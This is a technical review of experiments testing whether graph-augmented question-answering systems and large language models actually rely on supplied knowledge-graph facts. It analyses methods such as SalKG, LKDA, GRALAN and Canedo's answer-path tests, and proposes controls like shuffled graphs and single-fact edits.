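1. Train one copy of the model on the right graphs and another on shuffled graphs. The first should be clearly more accurate.
2. Replace the concepts in the subgraphs with unrelated ones, but keep everything that an edge counter uses. Again, train a separate copy on the altered graphs. If it does worse, the model must use more than counts.
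3. Edit single facts and see whether the answer changes as the facts imply. If the graph links "classroom" to "library" instead of "schoolroom", the score for "library" should rise. It should rise by more than it does after an irrelevant edit to an edge of the same type.

The third test can also detect chaining. Take the path from "child" through "classroom" to "schoolroom". Let s₁₁ be the score for "schoolroom" with both facts in the graph, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the scores with only the first or only the second, and s₀₀ the score with neither. Then

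interaction = s₁₁ − s₁₀ − s₀₁ + s₀₀.

For the Graph Soft Counter, the interaction between two edges is exactly zero, because each edge adds a fixed amount whatever else the graph contains. A module that chains facts should give a positive interaction, because neither fact alone connects "child" to "schoolroom". If the scores are 1.0 with neither fact, 1.1 with either one and 1.8 with both, the interaction is 1.8 − 1.1 − 1.1 + 1.0 = 0.6. A final network that isn't additive could make any two edges interact, so the comparison should include pairs of edges of the same types that share no concept.

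### SalKG: teaching a model when the graph helps

Chan and colleagues start from the idea that a graph may help with one question and hurt with another. Their method, SalKG, first trains a model with a graph module and a text encoder without one. It then compares the probabilities that the two give to each answer choice in the training questions:

usefulness = p_graph − p_text for the correct choice,
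usefulness = p_text − p_graph for a wrong choice.

If the result is above 0.01, SalKG labels the subgraph for that choice as useful. It also labels parts of the subgraph, which are concepts for MHGRN and paths for PathGen and the Relation Network (RN). In the main version, it removes one part at a time and measures how far the probability of the choice falls. A fall raises the part's score if the choice is correct and lowers it if the choice is wrong. SalKG then labels the top-scoring 10% of parts as useful.

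A new model then trains on the questions and the labels together, with the loss

task loss + λ × label loss,

where λ sets how much the labels matter. SalKG-Coarse learns to predict whether the whole subgraph is useful, and uses the prediction to weight the outputs of the two original models. SalKG-Fine trains the graph module's attention to favour the useful parts. SalKG-Hybrid does both.

The table gives accuracy in percent with RoBERTa-large. The second row is a control in which the attention learns from randomly chosen parts.

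| Training | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | CommonsenseQA, PathGen | CommonsenseQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, PathGen | OpenBookQA, RN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 73.14 | 72.58 | 71.37 | 68.87 | 68.40 | 66.80 |
| Random attention targets | 73.09 | 71.26 | 69.08 | 57.60 | 55.13 | 48.53 |
| SalKG-Fine | 70.00 | 72.12 | 71.64 | 64.82 | 51.51 | 62.29 |
| SalKG-Coarse | 73.64 | 73.07 | 73.11 | 69.93 | 70.02 | 71.29 |
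| SalKG-Hybrid | 73.37 | 72.67 | 74.13 | 70.20 | 69.80 | 70.47 |

The largest gain Chan and colleagues report is 2.76 points, or about 34 questions, for SalKG-Hybrid with RN on CommonsenseQA. With MHGRN and PathGen, the best version gains only half a point on that benchmark. Of the 11 comparisons they tested for significance across the three benchmarks, two had p-values below 0.05, both with RN. Even the best score, 74.13%, is about the same as the Graph Soft Counter's.

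Most of SalKG's improvement may also come from learning when to ignore the graph, which is useful in practice but close to the opposite of making the model use it. SalKG-Fine, the version that directly changes what the graph module attends to, lowers accuracy in five of the six columns. Chan and colleagues think it overfits because it must attend to particular parts of the graph even when the whole graph is useless. SalKG-Coarse, which can give the graph model little weight, improves on normal training in every column.

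It is also unclear what the coarse labels measure. A subgraph counts as useful if one trained model did better than another on that answer choice, and some of those differences would disappear if both models were trained again. In an analysis of MHGRN with BERT-base, useful and useless subgraphs looked almost the same, averaging 126 and 121 concepts. For PathGen with RoBERTa-large, ten people rated sample paths from 46 subgraphs on a scale from 0 to 2. Paths from useful subgraphs averaged 0.93 and paths from useless ones 0.94. The raters agreed poorly (κ = 0.21), and three paths can't represent a large subgraph, so the ratings are only weak evidence that the labels have little to do with relevant facts.

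The labels contain some information. When SalKG-Coarse was trained on random labels, its CommonsenseQA accuracy with MHGRN was 2.6 points lower, at 71.06%. But SalKG-Coarse might predict when the graph model is more reliable without using the facts in the graph, by recognising the kinds of question on which the text encoder tends to fail.

### Why the oracle scores are so high

Chan and colleagues also tested "oracle" models, which receive the usefulness labels for the test questions. The best one scored 98.63% on CommonsenseQA, above the human score of 88.9%. The researchers describe these results as upper bounds on how much a model could benefit from the labels. Computing a label requires the correct answer, so the results don't estimate how much knowledge the graph contains.

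An invented example shows how the answer leaks through the coarse labels. Suppose that "schoolroom" is correct and the two models give these probabilities:

| Choice | Graph model | Text encoder | Oracle uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| schoolroom (correct) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| library | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| office building | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The graph model would answer "library" and the text encoder "office building". The oracle takes the higher probability for the correct choice and the lower one for each wrong choice, so it would answer "schoolroom" even though both models were wrong. In a single run with BERT-base and PathGen, at least one of the two models was right on 66.08% of the questions, but the coarse oracle scored 68.57%, so it got at least 31 questions right that both models had missed. SalKG-Coarse, which has to predict the labels, scored 56.65% in that run, the same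 as the graph model alone.

The fine labels also leak the answer. They mark the parts of the graph that support the correct choice and the parts that count against the wrong ones. The oracle trains with these marks as an attention mask, so it could learn to identify the correct choice from the kind of mask it receives. Running the oracle on shuffled graphs would be a good check, since a high score there could not come from relevant facts.

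### What the random targets show about attention

Training MHGRN on CommonsenseQA with random attention targets hardly changed its accuracy (73.09%, against 73.14% with normal training). This suggests that MHGRN doesn't need to learn which concepts to attend to. Random targets can't be predicted for a new question, so the best general way to match them is to give all concepts similar weights. The control therefore resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights, provided that λ was large enough to change the attention. It covers only MHGRN's weights on concepts, not its separate weights on paths.

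The result is also the exception, because accuracy fell by 1.3 to 6.6 points when Chan and colleagues ran the same control with five other combinations of graph module and text encoder on CommonsenseQA. RN with RoBERTa-large fell to 69.08%, slightly below the text encoder alone, so RN's gain may depend on learned attention.

On OpenBookQA, random targets cut MHGRN's accuracy from 68.87% to 57.60%. The graph had added only 0.14 points there, so a model that stopped using its graph module but kept an undamaged text encoder should still have scored about 68.7%. The extra 11-point loss suggests that the random targets damaged the encoder, not that attention matters more on this benchmark. MHGRN's attention depends on the text vector, so training adjusts the encoder to fit the targets as well as the questions, and OpenBookQA has fewer training questions to correct the damage. Neither result is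 evidence that normal attention finds the relevant facts.

### SalKG on altered graphs

Chan and colleagues come closest to the second test when they permute either the relation labels or the concept labels in the graph. The table gives percent accuracy on CommonsenseQA with RoBERTa-large.

| Model | True graph | Relations permuted | Concepts permuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHGRN, normal training | 73.14 | 67.41 | 67.35 |
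| MHGRN, SalKG-Coarse | 73.64 | 72.53 | 71.83 |
| RN, normal training | 71.37 | 68.95 | 70.48 |
| RN, SalKG-Coarse | 73.11 | 72.43 | 71.20 |
| RN, SalKG-Hybrid | 74.13 | 68.77 | 69.57 |

SalKG-Coarse loses the least. With permuted relations, it keeps most of its advantage over the text encoder, about 70% with MHGRN and 80% with RN. Chan and colleagues explain that it can ignore a bad graph, but this robustness is a bad sign for a model that is supposed to rely on facts.

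SalKG-Hybrid with RN, the version with the largest gain, loses all of it under both changes. This is the paper's best evidence that a SalKG model depends on its graph, but it isn't enough to pass the second test. Chan and colleagues don't specify whether they also trained the models on permuted graphs. Normally trained MHGRN falls more than two points below the text encoder, which looks like the disturbance seen in Raman and colleagues' frozen models. The order of steps also matters. If Chan and colleagues permuted the concepts before retrieving the subgraphs, the number of edges between question and answer would change, and a model that only counts edges would also lose its gain.

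### LKDA: training the graph module to agree with the full model

Zhai and Zubiaga take a more direct approach. Their measure, LM-KG Fidelity, is the share of answers that stay the same when they disconnect a trained model's text encoder. The idea is that a graph module can explain the model's answers only if it would give the same answers on its own.

Their training method, LKDA (LM-KG Distribution-aware Alignment), adds a penalty for disagreement. Let P be the full model's probabilities for the answer choices, Q the probabilities without the text encoder, and A the average of the two. The loss is then

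cross-entropy + λ · J(P, Q), with J(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ A) + ½ KL(Q ‖ A)

in the usual form of the penalty, which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when P and Q are identical. The table gives test results in percent.

| Model and benchmark | Fidelity before | Fidelity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN, CommonsenseQA | 39.8 | 98.7 | 73.3 | 73.4 |
| GreaseLM, CommonsenseQA | 40.7 | 98.0 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
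| MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | 51.0 | 95.0 | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| QA-GNN, OpenBookQA | 45.5 | 98.0 | 70.4 | 80.0 |
| GreaseLM, OpenBookQA | 62.7 | 99.6 | 71.6 | 82.4 |
| MHGRN, OpenBookQA | 73.0 | 97.4 | 67.4 | 66.6 |

High fidelity after training is unsurprising, because the penalty directly trains the two versions to agree. It also doesn't show why they agree. If the full model always gave the graph module's answer, fidelity would be perfect even if the module only counted edges or got its answer from the text encoder by another route.

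The accuracy figures make the second possibility likely. If a model is right on 73.4% of the questions and only 1.3% of its answers change without the text encoder, the disconnected model must be right on at least

73.4 − 1.3 = 72.1%.

That is the minimum for QA-GNN on CommonsenseQA. For MHGRN it is 71.2 − 5.0 = 66.2%. In Aglionby and Teufel's experiments, MHGRN scored only 24.7% with the right graphs when the final network had no text vector, and QA-GNN scored 30.5% with a frozen encoder. LKDA gives the graph module a richer training signal by using the full model's probabilities as well as the correct answers, but this alone seems very unlikely to add some 40 points on the same benchmark.

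The concept vectors, which Zhai and Zubiaga leave in place when they disconnect the encoder, may explain the difference. One appendix describes them as pretrained vectors, but another describes node features that come from passing the question and the answer choice through RoBERTa-large. If the second description is right, the "disconnected" graph module still receives an encoding of the text. QA-GNN's relevance scores could also carry information about the text into the module. The penalty would favor such routes, because the model can easily make P and Q agree by sending the text encoder's answer through them.

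The paper reports no test with shuffled graphs. If QA-GNN trained with LKDA on irrelevant graphs still reached 73% accuracy and 98% fidelity, both results would come from text information passing through the graph module, not from knowledge in the graph.

The rise in accuracy on OpenBookQA is harder to explain. QA-GNN answers 48 more questions correctly and GreaseLM 54 more, far more than sampling error would produce. Zhai and Zubiaga suggest that LKDA helps models make better use of structured knowledge. If so, accuracy should also improve on CommonsenseQA, whose questions come from ConceptNet, but it rises there by at most 0.1 points. MHGRN gets slightly worse on OpenBookQA. Scores of 80% to 83% are more typical of graph models that use AristoRoBERTa, which reads science facts as text, but Zhai and Zubiaga report using plain RoBERTa-large. An independent rerun with a text-only baseline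 would be more useful than further fidelity scores.

### Removing the nodes with the most attention

Zhai and Zubiaga also remove concept vectors from the last graph layer of QA-GNN and GreaseLM and measure accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Removing 10% of the vectors hardly changes the accuracy of the original QA-GNN but lowers that of the LKDA version by about ten points. In the LKDA models, removing the concepts with the most attention lowers accuracy more than removing random ones.

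This is better evidence than a plausible-looking path, because it comes from changing the model's input and measuring the effect. It shows that the LKDA models depend on their concept vectors, and that attention weights give some indication of which concepts matter. Concepts with high weights matter more partly because they contribute a larger share of the messages. Random removal also hurts the LKDA models much more than removal hurts the originals, so most of the difference between the old and new models reflects the new models' greater dependence on the graph module as a whole.

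The curves don't show that the facts matter. By the last layer, a concept's vector combines information from its neighbours and possibly from the text, so removing "classroom" could erase part of the question's encoding as well as anything the module computed from (child, AtLocation, classroom). Removing one edge before the first layer, and comparing the effect with that of removing another edge of the same type, would test a fact much more directly.

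### Newer designs for large language models

Work from 2026 applies similar ideas to large language models that receive a retrieved subgraph. *Ex-GraphRAG* (Sade, Arun and colleagues, 2026) makes the graph module's calculation transparent by design. It replaces message passing with a sum over nodes. Leaving out a final transformation, the graph vector is

Σ_j w_j f(x_j),

where x_j is the vector of node j, f is a small network, and w_j depends on the distances between j and the other nodes. Each term is exactly what that node contributes, so nobody has to estimate it from attention.

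On STaRK-Prime, a set of biomedical questions, this design loses little accuracy when the subgraphs are small. Llama 3.1 8B's first answer was correct 28.5% of the time with this design, compared with 29.7% with the best ordinary graph network. With larger subgraphs that reach several steps from the starting nodes, the design scored 29.3%, compared with 34.1% for the best alternative.

The formula gives the graph vector exactly, but it doesn't by itself explain the answer, because the language model also receives the subgraph as text. The formula also leaves out relations, so the graph module treats (child, AtLocation, classroom) and (child, Antonym, classroom) alike. The model can learn which one the graph contains only from the text. So this module can't rely on facts in the full sense, however much the model depends on its output.

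Sade and colleagues found that the text matters a great deal. When they cut it to the 25 nodes that contributed most to the graph vector, accuracy on the larger subgraphs fell from 29.3% to 21.2%. They attribute this to the loss of low-scoring nodes, such as drug classes, that connect the important ones. If they are right, the result is encouraging, because a model that chains facts needs the intermediate steps. But accuracy could also have fallen because the shortened text no longer included the correct answer. Either way, a node's contribution to the graph vector is a poor guide to its importance for the whole system.

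Another approach is to design the model so that it has to use the graph to reach an answer. *Structure-Internalized Rule Language Model for Faithful Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) combines a language model that generates rules with a partly symbolic reasoner, and uses feedback on faithfulness during training. A rule might be that if X is found in Y, and Y is another word for Z, then X is found in Z. If the reasoner can answer only by applying such rules to stored triples, deleting a triple should remove every answer that depends on it, which makes the third test easy to run. The system beats 17 baselines across 36 benchmarks, but these accuracy results don't show whether its answers depend on particular facts.

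Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough*, use a task that depends only on the graph, so the question text can't help the model answer. The model must give the number of steps between two nodes, from one to five, so guessing scores 20%. Their system, S2GE, samples the part of the graph around the two nodes, marks which node is which, and turns the nodes into vectors that LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct reads like words. During training, a second loss keeps the vectors of connected nodes similar. S2GE scores between 36.5% and 76.6% on four graphs.

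S2GE's reported lead over the best earlier system averages 53.5 points, but much of it comes from formatting. G-Retriever, one of the earlier systems, scored zero because none of its replies consisted of a single whole number. When Guo and colleagues extracted the number from its replies, it scored 20.3% to 45.8%. With that correction, S2GE's average lead is still large, at about 23 points.

Guo and colleagues then compare readable graphs with shuffled graphs and with no graph, which is close to the first test. They describe three patterns of results, "harmful-shuffle", "shuffle-robust" and "no-graph-saturated". Judging by these names, the answers don't always depend on a readable graph, even though the system was built to make graphs readable and the task is only about graphs. Where the answers do depend on it, they depend only on the connections, since the number of steps from "child" to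 "schoolroom" would be the same if every relation along the way were false.

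## Do current language models use the graph facts they are given?

A large language model can receive graph facts as text or as vectors. For text, a program puts triples such as (child, AtLocation, classroom) in the prompt as ordinary words, along with the question. For vectors, a graph encoder, usually a graph neural network, processes the subgraph, and the language model receives the encoder's output as if it were a few extra words.

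GRALAN, a system that Pirrò (2026) describes in *The Graph Language*, gives a language model part of the graph as vectors. It selects a subgraph around the question's concepts, encodes it, and adjusts the resulting vectors to fit both the question and the language model. The language model, whose own parameters stay frozen, reads one vector for the whole subgraph, vectors for the five most relevant nodes, the words of the question and a marker for the answer. A classifier then uses the output at that marker to choose an entity from the subgraph.

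Both methods need the same controls as the older graph modules (no graph, random facts and shuffled graphs), because extra text or trained vectors can change a model's score even if the facts don't matter. Researchers can also remove or alter only the answer path, the facts that lead from the question to the answer, to test whether those facts matter.

### Recall, copying and following a path

Suppose the prompt contains (child, AtLocation, classroom) and (classroom, Synonym, schoolroom), and the question is where a child would sit at a desk. A model could answer "schoolroom" by recalling it from training, by copying it from the prompt because it names a suitable kind of place, or by following the path, which means combining the two facts.

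The controls affect these routes differently:

| Change to the prompt | Recall | Copying | Following the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all the facts | Still right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Supply another question's facts | Still right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Replace only the facts off the path | Still right | Usually right | Still right |
| Rename the concepts with invented words, in the question too | Wrong | Still right | Still right |
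| Remove the first fact on the path, but keep the one with the answer | Still right | Usually right | Wrong |

Comparing a language model's answers with and without the graph facts can show that it doesn't rely on recall alone. But the model may still be copying the answer from the prompt instead of following the path of facts that leads to it. To distinguish the two, a test must either change the path while leaving the answer in the prompt, or use a question whose answer no single fact contains.

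### An earlier warning from random facts

In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already found that irrelevant facts could work as well as relevant ones in older language models such as BERT. They studied five systems that add facts to these models, training and testing each one with facts matched to the text and again with facts drawn at random. For some systems, they also replaced the facts with random numbers.

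ERNIE, one of these systems, was tested on a task that assigns types to the things a sentence mentions. It scored an F1 of 75.33 with matched facts, 75.37 with random facts, and 75.07 with random numbers. BERT alone scored 73.56, so ERNIE kept nearly all of its improvement over BERT without any relevant facts. On identifying medical terms, K-BERT, which inserts triples into the text, scored 94.00 with matched facts and 93.89 with random ones.

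Fu and colleagues suggest that the extra input acts like noise that makes training more robust. Some of the improvement could also come from ERNIE's earlier training, which included knowledge from a graph. Either way, a higher score than BERT's is poor evidence that ERNIE used the facts it received for this task. It could have learned to do the task without them, like the models trained on shuffled graphs.

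Relevant facts did matter in a later test by Fu and colleagues, who gave BERT very short descriptions, such as that Grumpy Cat is a cat and an animal, and asked it to identify the relation between two things in a sentence. F1 was 84.89 for BERT alone, 87.34 with matched descriptions and 83.43 with random ones. They also tried ChatGPT on a sample from a similar task, where it scored 88% without triples, 88% with ordinary triples and 92% with the short descriptions. They didn't test ChatGPT with random descriptions, so the four-point rise doesn't show that the content of the descriptions was responsible.

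### Facts as text: what happens when the answer path stays

The most thorough experiments on text are in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026). Canedo tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 125 questions about Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. Each question comes with a database query that finds its answer, so the triples on the answer path are known. The standard prompt contains the path and other true facts about nearby entities, for a total of 50 triples.

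Canedo used two main prompts. The strict prompt instructs the model to answer only from the supplied facts and to list the ones it used. The permissive prompt also lets the model use its own knowledge. The scores are F1, which here measures how closely the words of the answer match those of the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

| Facts in the prompt | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
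| The question's own subgraph | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Answer path kept, all other facts from another question | 0.583 | not tested |
| Another question's whole subgraph | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299, with different wording |

The second row covers only four of the six models. Replacing the surrounding facts changed their F1 by +0.003 (95% interval −0.019 to +0.031). Answers recalled from memory could have hidden an effect, so Canedo also looked at the 48 questions that the models could not answer unaided. On those questions, F1 changed by +0.015 (interval −0.035 to +0.066).

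This null result differs from the earlier ones because Canedo kept the relevant facts and replaced only the rest. When Aglionby and Teufel shuffled the graphs, the models lost the relevant facts and still answered almost as well. In Canedo's experiment, the path took up 23 of the 50 triples on average, so about half of the prompt stayed the same. In the other half, irrelevant facts about distant entities replaced irrelevant facts about nearby ones. A model that followed the path perfectly should therefore also produce a null result.

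Losing the path had a large effect. Under the permissive prompt, replacing a question's subgraph with another question's lowered F1 from 0.627 to 0.231, a loss of 63%. These models clearly depend on which facts they receive, at least on these questions. F1 fell even further under the strict prompt, but that result is harder to interpret because the prompt itself prevents the models from answering from memory. With no facts, the models scored 0.035 under the strict prompt and 0.299 when Canedo asked them to answer as well as they could.

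This difference also led Canedo to withdraw an earlier finding. The first comparison used the strict prompt with facts and a freer prompt without them, which made the graph appear to hurt performance on questions of three or four steps. When both conditions used the strict prompt, the correct facts helped on questions of one to three steps, and the result for four steps was inconclusive.

The models also seem to use the relations in the facts. Canedo wrote the same triples in seven formats, five of which give each relation a readable name. The other two give only Wikidata's codes, such as P166 for "award received". On one-step questions, the best and worst of all seven formats differed by 0.234 F1, while the five with readable names differed by at most 0.021. The formats with codes also have a different syntax, so the names may not explain the whole difference, but the result is consistent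 with the models using the relation's name to find the right fact.

Canedo measures "evidence faithfulness" as the share of the triples a model cites that match a triple in the prompt. It fell slightly, from 0.914 to 0.888, when unrelated facts replaced the surrounding ones. Canedo interprets the fall as more frequent citation of irrelevant facts, but an irrelevant fact in the prompt would still count as a match. The fall may come from misquoted or invented facts instead.

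Even a perfect score on this measure wouldn't make the citations faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because a model can recall an answer and then find a triple that supports it. When Canedo required the models to list their evidence before answering, evidence faithfulness rose by 0.028 but answer F1 fell by 0.021.

### How much the facts matter depends on the model

The six models Canedo tested reacted differently when given the subgraph for another question. Under the permissive prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.387 with these wrong facts and 0.334 with no facts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027 with the wrong facts. The two conditions used differently worded prompts, which may account for part of each change. But every model got the same wording, so it can't easily explain why some scores rose and others fell sharply.

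Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026), in *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, also found large differences between models. They asked three models to propose solutions to 100 problems in battery science, and supplied 15 to 18 triples on each problem's materials, failures and mechanisms. Among other things, they measured the share of the graph's entities that appeared in the proposal. This share was 0.290 higher with real graphs than with random graphs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.038 higher for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.008 higher for Mistral-7B.

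They also mixed up the relations in the graph and measured how well the wording of each proposal matched the relation types. Gemini scored 0.187 higher with the real relations and Llama 0.010 higher, while Mistral scored 0.080 lower. So Gemini appears to respond to the relations as well as the entities. But a proposal can score higher on these measures by repeating the graph, without being any better. The models also produced much of the graph's content when they received no graph, so it is hard to rule out that they were recalling that content rather than using the graph.

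### What happens when part of the path is missing?

*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) tests which parts of a path through the graph influence the answer by removing a node, an edge or a whole triple and checking whether the answer changes. The system answers multiple-choice questions with a medical graph that a language model extracted from articles. It finds the shortest paths between the concepts in a question, rewrites them as short paragraphs and uses these to search for relevant documents.

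Removing a triple had the strongest effect in 57 of 128 cases on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams. Removing a node had the strongest effect in 41 cases and removing an edge in 30. On the broader benchmark MMLU, the counts were 23 for triples, 6 for nodes and 8 for edges, out of 37 cases. Since the counts add up to the number of cases, they seem to show only which kind of removal had the strongest effect, not how often the answer stayed the same.

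An example from Balanos and colleagues shows why a changed answer is difficult to interpret. The model was asked for the medical term for the kind of condition in which a baby's lungs are underdeveloped because there was too little amniotic fluid. The retrieved path links both problems to high blood pressure in the newborn's lungs. With the full path, the model answered "an association". When the researchers removed the middle concept, or just the relation in the second triple, it switched to "a sequence", the correct term. When they removed the whole second triple, it answered "an association" again.

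The path therefore influenced the answer, but apparently for the worse, and neither fact on it is related to the term. Removing one relation also had more effect than removing the whole triple that contained it. This looks more like sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, or to the documents found with it, than reasoning from the facts. The system would still present high blood pressure in the lungs to the user as the most important condition for answering.

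In *Divide by Question, Conquer by Agent* (2025), a system that divides a graph among several language-model agents became steadily less accurate as more of the paths supporting the answer were removed. This shows that the system depends on those paths, but removing them can also remove the answer itself. *MissDiag* (2026) proposes a finer test that compares the same system on complete and incomplete graphs and distinguishes the loss of edges next to the answer from other losses.

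Deliberately false facts can do more damage than missing ones. Canedo cites an experiment by Zhao and colleagues on RoG, a system that answers questions from a graph, in which adversarial triples lowered its F1 from 70% to 38%. The triples would not have affected a system that only recalled its answers.

### Facts as vectors: does the encoder add anything?

Pirrò reports that GRALAN's vectors raised the average score of the language model FLAN-T5-XXL from 65.9% without a graph to 85.3% on four multiple-choice benchmarks that use ConceptNet. Supplying facts as text instead lowered the average to between 54.0% and 62.5%, depending on how the facts were chosen. Irrelevant facts may have done more harm here than in Canedo's study, because FLAN-T5-XXL is older than the models in that study and the text was not guaranteed to contain an answer path.

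But GRALAN is trained on each benchmark, unlike the unaided language model. Fine-tuning the whole language model, which Pirrò lists separately from the methods that use a graph, averages 78.2%. On OpenBookQA it scores 89.4%, about two questions behind GRALAN's 89.9%. Most of GRALAN's advantage in the average comes from a 24-point lead on PIQA, the benchmark about handling physical objects. Pirrò doesn't test random or shuffled graphs, so it is unclear how much of that lead depends on the facts in the graph.

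A fairer baseline would include trained vectors but no graph. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (Petkar, K and colleagues, 2025) uses such a baseline, called soft prompting. It gives a language model ten trainable vectors that are the same for every input, so they can adapt the model to the task but can't describe a particular graph. The paper compares this baseline with GraphToken and TEA-GLM, two systems whose ten vectors come from a graph encoder.

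In their first tests, models predict the category of a node, such as the topic of a paper in a citation network. The table gives accuracy in percent, with Llama3-8B as the language model. GraphSAGE is a graph neural network that works without a language model.

| System | Arxiv | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, no graph | 76.03 | 28.69 | 18.21 |
| TEA-GLM | 73.08 | 82.26 | 48.05 |
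| GraphToken | 75.49 | 86.72 | 53.23 |
| GraphSAGE | 73.00 | 87.31 | 72.26 |

On Arxiv, the vectors from the graph add nothing to what the language model gets from the text. On Cora and CiteSeer they make a large difference, but the graph network does at least as well on its own. Petkar and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the graph vectors for these two datasets, and it nearly matched the full systems. So the vectors can give a language model useful information, but these tasks don't require the model to combine it with the text.

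Petkar and colleagues therefore built CLEGR, a benchmark of over 54,000 questions about invented subway maps. Some questions only require looking up a fact, such as the music played at a station. Others require combining facts, for example to find the shortest route that avoids dirty stations. The systems with graph encoders did no better than the soft-prompted models on either kind, even on maps with nearly three times as many stations.

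Every model also received the map as text, so the experiment shows that the encoder added little when the models already had the facts in that form, not that they ignored the graph.

Removing individual vectors is a more direct test of whether a model depends on them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Graph Tokens Sink*, do this with TEA-GLM and with LLaGA, which gives the language model a separate vector for each sampled neighbour of a node. They find that a few graph vectors produce extremely large values inside the language model, but that removing the two most extreme ones hardly changes accuracy. LLaGA's accuracy on Cora falls from 88.4% to 88.0%. Removing two randomly chosen ordinary vectors lowers it to 80.5%.

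In LLaGA's case, this is because the two most extreme vectors are always padding, which fills empty places when a node has few neighbours. Large values inside the model, like large attention weights, are a poor guide to what its predictions depend on. Removing vectors at random suggests that LLaGA does depend on its other graph vectors, although part of the drop in performance could come from disrupting a sequence in which position encodes the structure of the graph. For TEA-GLM, removing two of its five vectors at random lowers its score by 12 points on Arxiv but by less than one point on Cora and PubMed.

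These removal experiments test node classification. A model could pass them using the text of neighbouring papers, without knowing how the papers are related, so they can't show that it follows a chain of facts to an answer.

### Invented facts separate recall from reading

In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested four OpenAI models, from the small GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5.2, on invented facts the models couldn't have learned in training. They created a graph of fictional drugs, diseases and symptoms and wrote 150 four-choice questions about it. Guessing would score 25%.

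The models scored between 21.3% and 23.3% without the graph. With it, GPT-4.1-nano scored 98.7% and the other three scored 100%. A second experiment mixed 80 invented facts with 24 textbook facts that the models already knew. The graph raised every model's accuracy on the invented facts to 100%, from between 22.5% and 32.5%. All four models scored 100% on the textbook facts with or without the graph.

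This is very strong evidence that language models can use supplied facts that they could not have recalled. The effect is also much larger than any graph gain on CommonsenseQA. The result for known facts is less informative because a score that starts at 100% can't rise. It also doesn't show whether the models used the graph or their memory when both gave the same answer. Testing them with altered textbook facts would have shown which source they used.

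On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, facts from a public medical graph changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points in either direction. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that the models already knew the public facts. That fits the results, but the retrieved facts may also have been insufficient to answer many of the questions. Both researchers work for the company that makes the graph database they tested, although the lack of improvement on MedQA does not favour their product.

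New facts aren't always as reliable a test as invented ones. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked about 13 drugs approved in 2026, the models got about 84% right without the graph, largely because parts of a drug's name indicate what it treats. *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025) replaces the entities in a real graph with made-up ones, which keeps the graph's structure but makes it much harder for models to answer from memory.

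Canedo's results with another question's subgraph support the same conclusion. Under the permissive prompt, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. Almost all the correct answers they gave despite the wrong facts therefore came from recall.

### Do the models follow the path or copy the answer?

The experiment with fictional drugs doesn't show whether the answering model can follow a path through the graph or only copy a result. GPT-4.1 wrote a database query for each question, the database ran it, and the answering model received only the resulting rows. If a query involved several steps, the database had already followed them. A program that looked up the answer without a language model also scored 100%, so answering required little more than matching the result to one of the four choices.

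Canedo's results don't settle the question either, because the swapped subgraphs removed both the path and the answer. The benefit of the correct facts shrinks as the path gets longer. Under the strict prompt, it is 0.809 F1 for one step, 0.521 for two and 0.268 for three. This could mean that the models read single facts well and combine them badly, but the questions differ in more than path length. Those with one or two steps come from one benchmark and the longer ones from another. The prompt also contained all the correct answers for every one-step question, but for only 11 of the 23 three-step questions that could be checked.

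Petkar and colleagues' invented subway maps give a cleaner comparison, because the models can't recall anything about the stations. The models answered nearly all the lookup questions correctly and did much worse on those that required reasoning over the map. Many of the harder questions involve counting or comparing, so failure to follow paths is not the only cause of the drop. The models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

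The best evidence that language models can combine supplied facts comes from CLUTRR, a benchmark of short stories about families. The model has to infer how two people are related from facts about other pairs of relatives. For example, if Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father, the model has to infer that Ann is Carl's grandmother. The story doesn't state this relationship, and the model can't have memorized it because the people are fictional.

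*Less but Sufficient* (2026) tests seven language models on CLUTRR with a short list of relevant facts. When the models had to choose an answer, one contradiction, made by reversing an edge, lowered their accuracy by a relative 31.8% to 42.4%, which would be 25 to 34 points for a model that started at 80%. The models are therefore sensitive to what a single fact states, including who is whose parent. But a contradiction can leave the question without a clear answer, so even a model that reasoned perfectly might lose accuracy.

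Irrelevant facts did far more harm here than in Canedo's experiments. When the models were allowed to decline to answer, they lost between 19% and 56% of their accuracy after two distracting facts were attached to the path. Canedo's replacement facts came from an unrelated question, so they offered few plausible wrong paths. A distracting fact that starts from a person on the path is much easier to confuse with the relevant one. Canedo's null result therefore doesn't generalize to all irrelevant facts.

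The order of the facts mattered too. Listing the same facts in a random order instead of along the path lowered accuracy by 5 to 25 points. Canedo found no such effect on the Wikidata questions, where the answer was usually written in the prompt. The models seem to combine facts on CLUTRR, but much less reliably when the prompt doesn't list them in path order.
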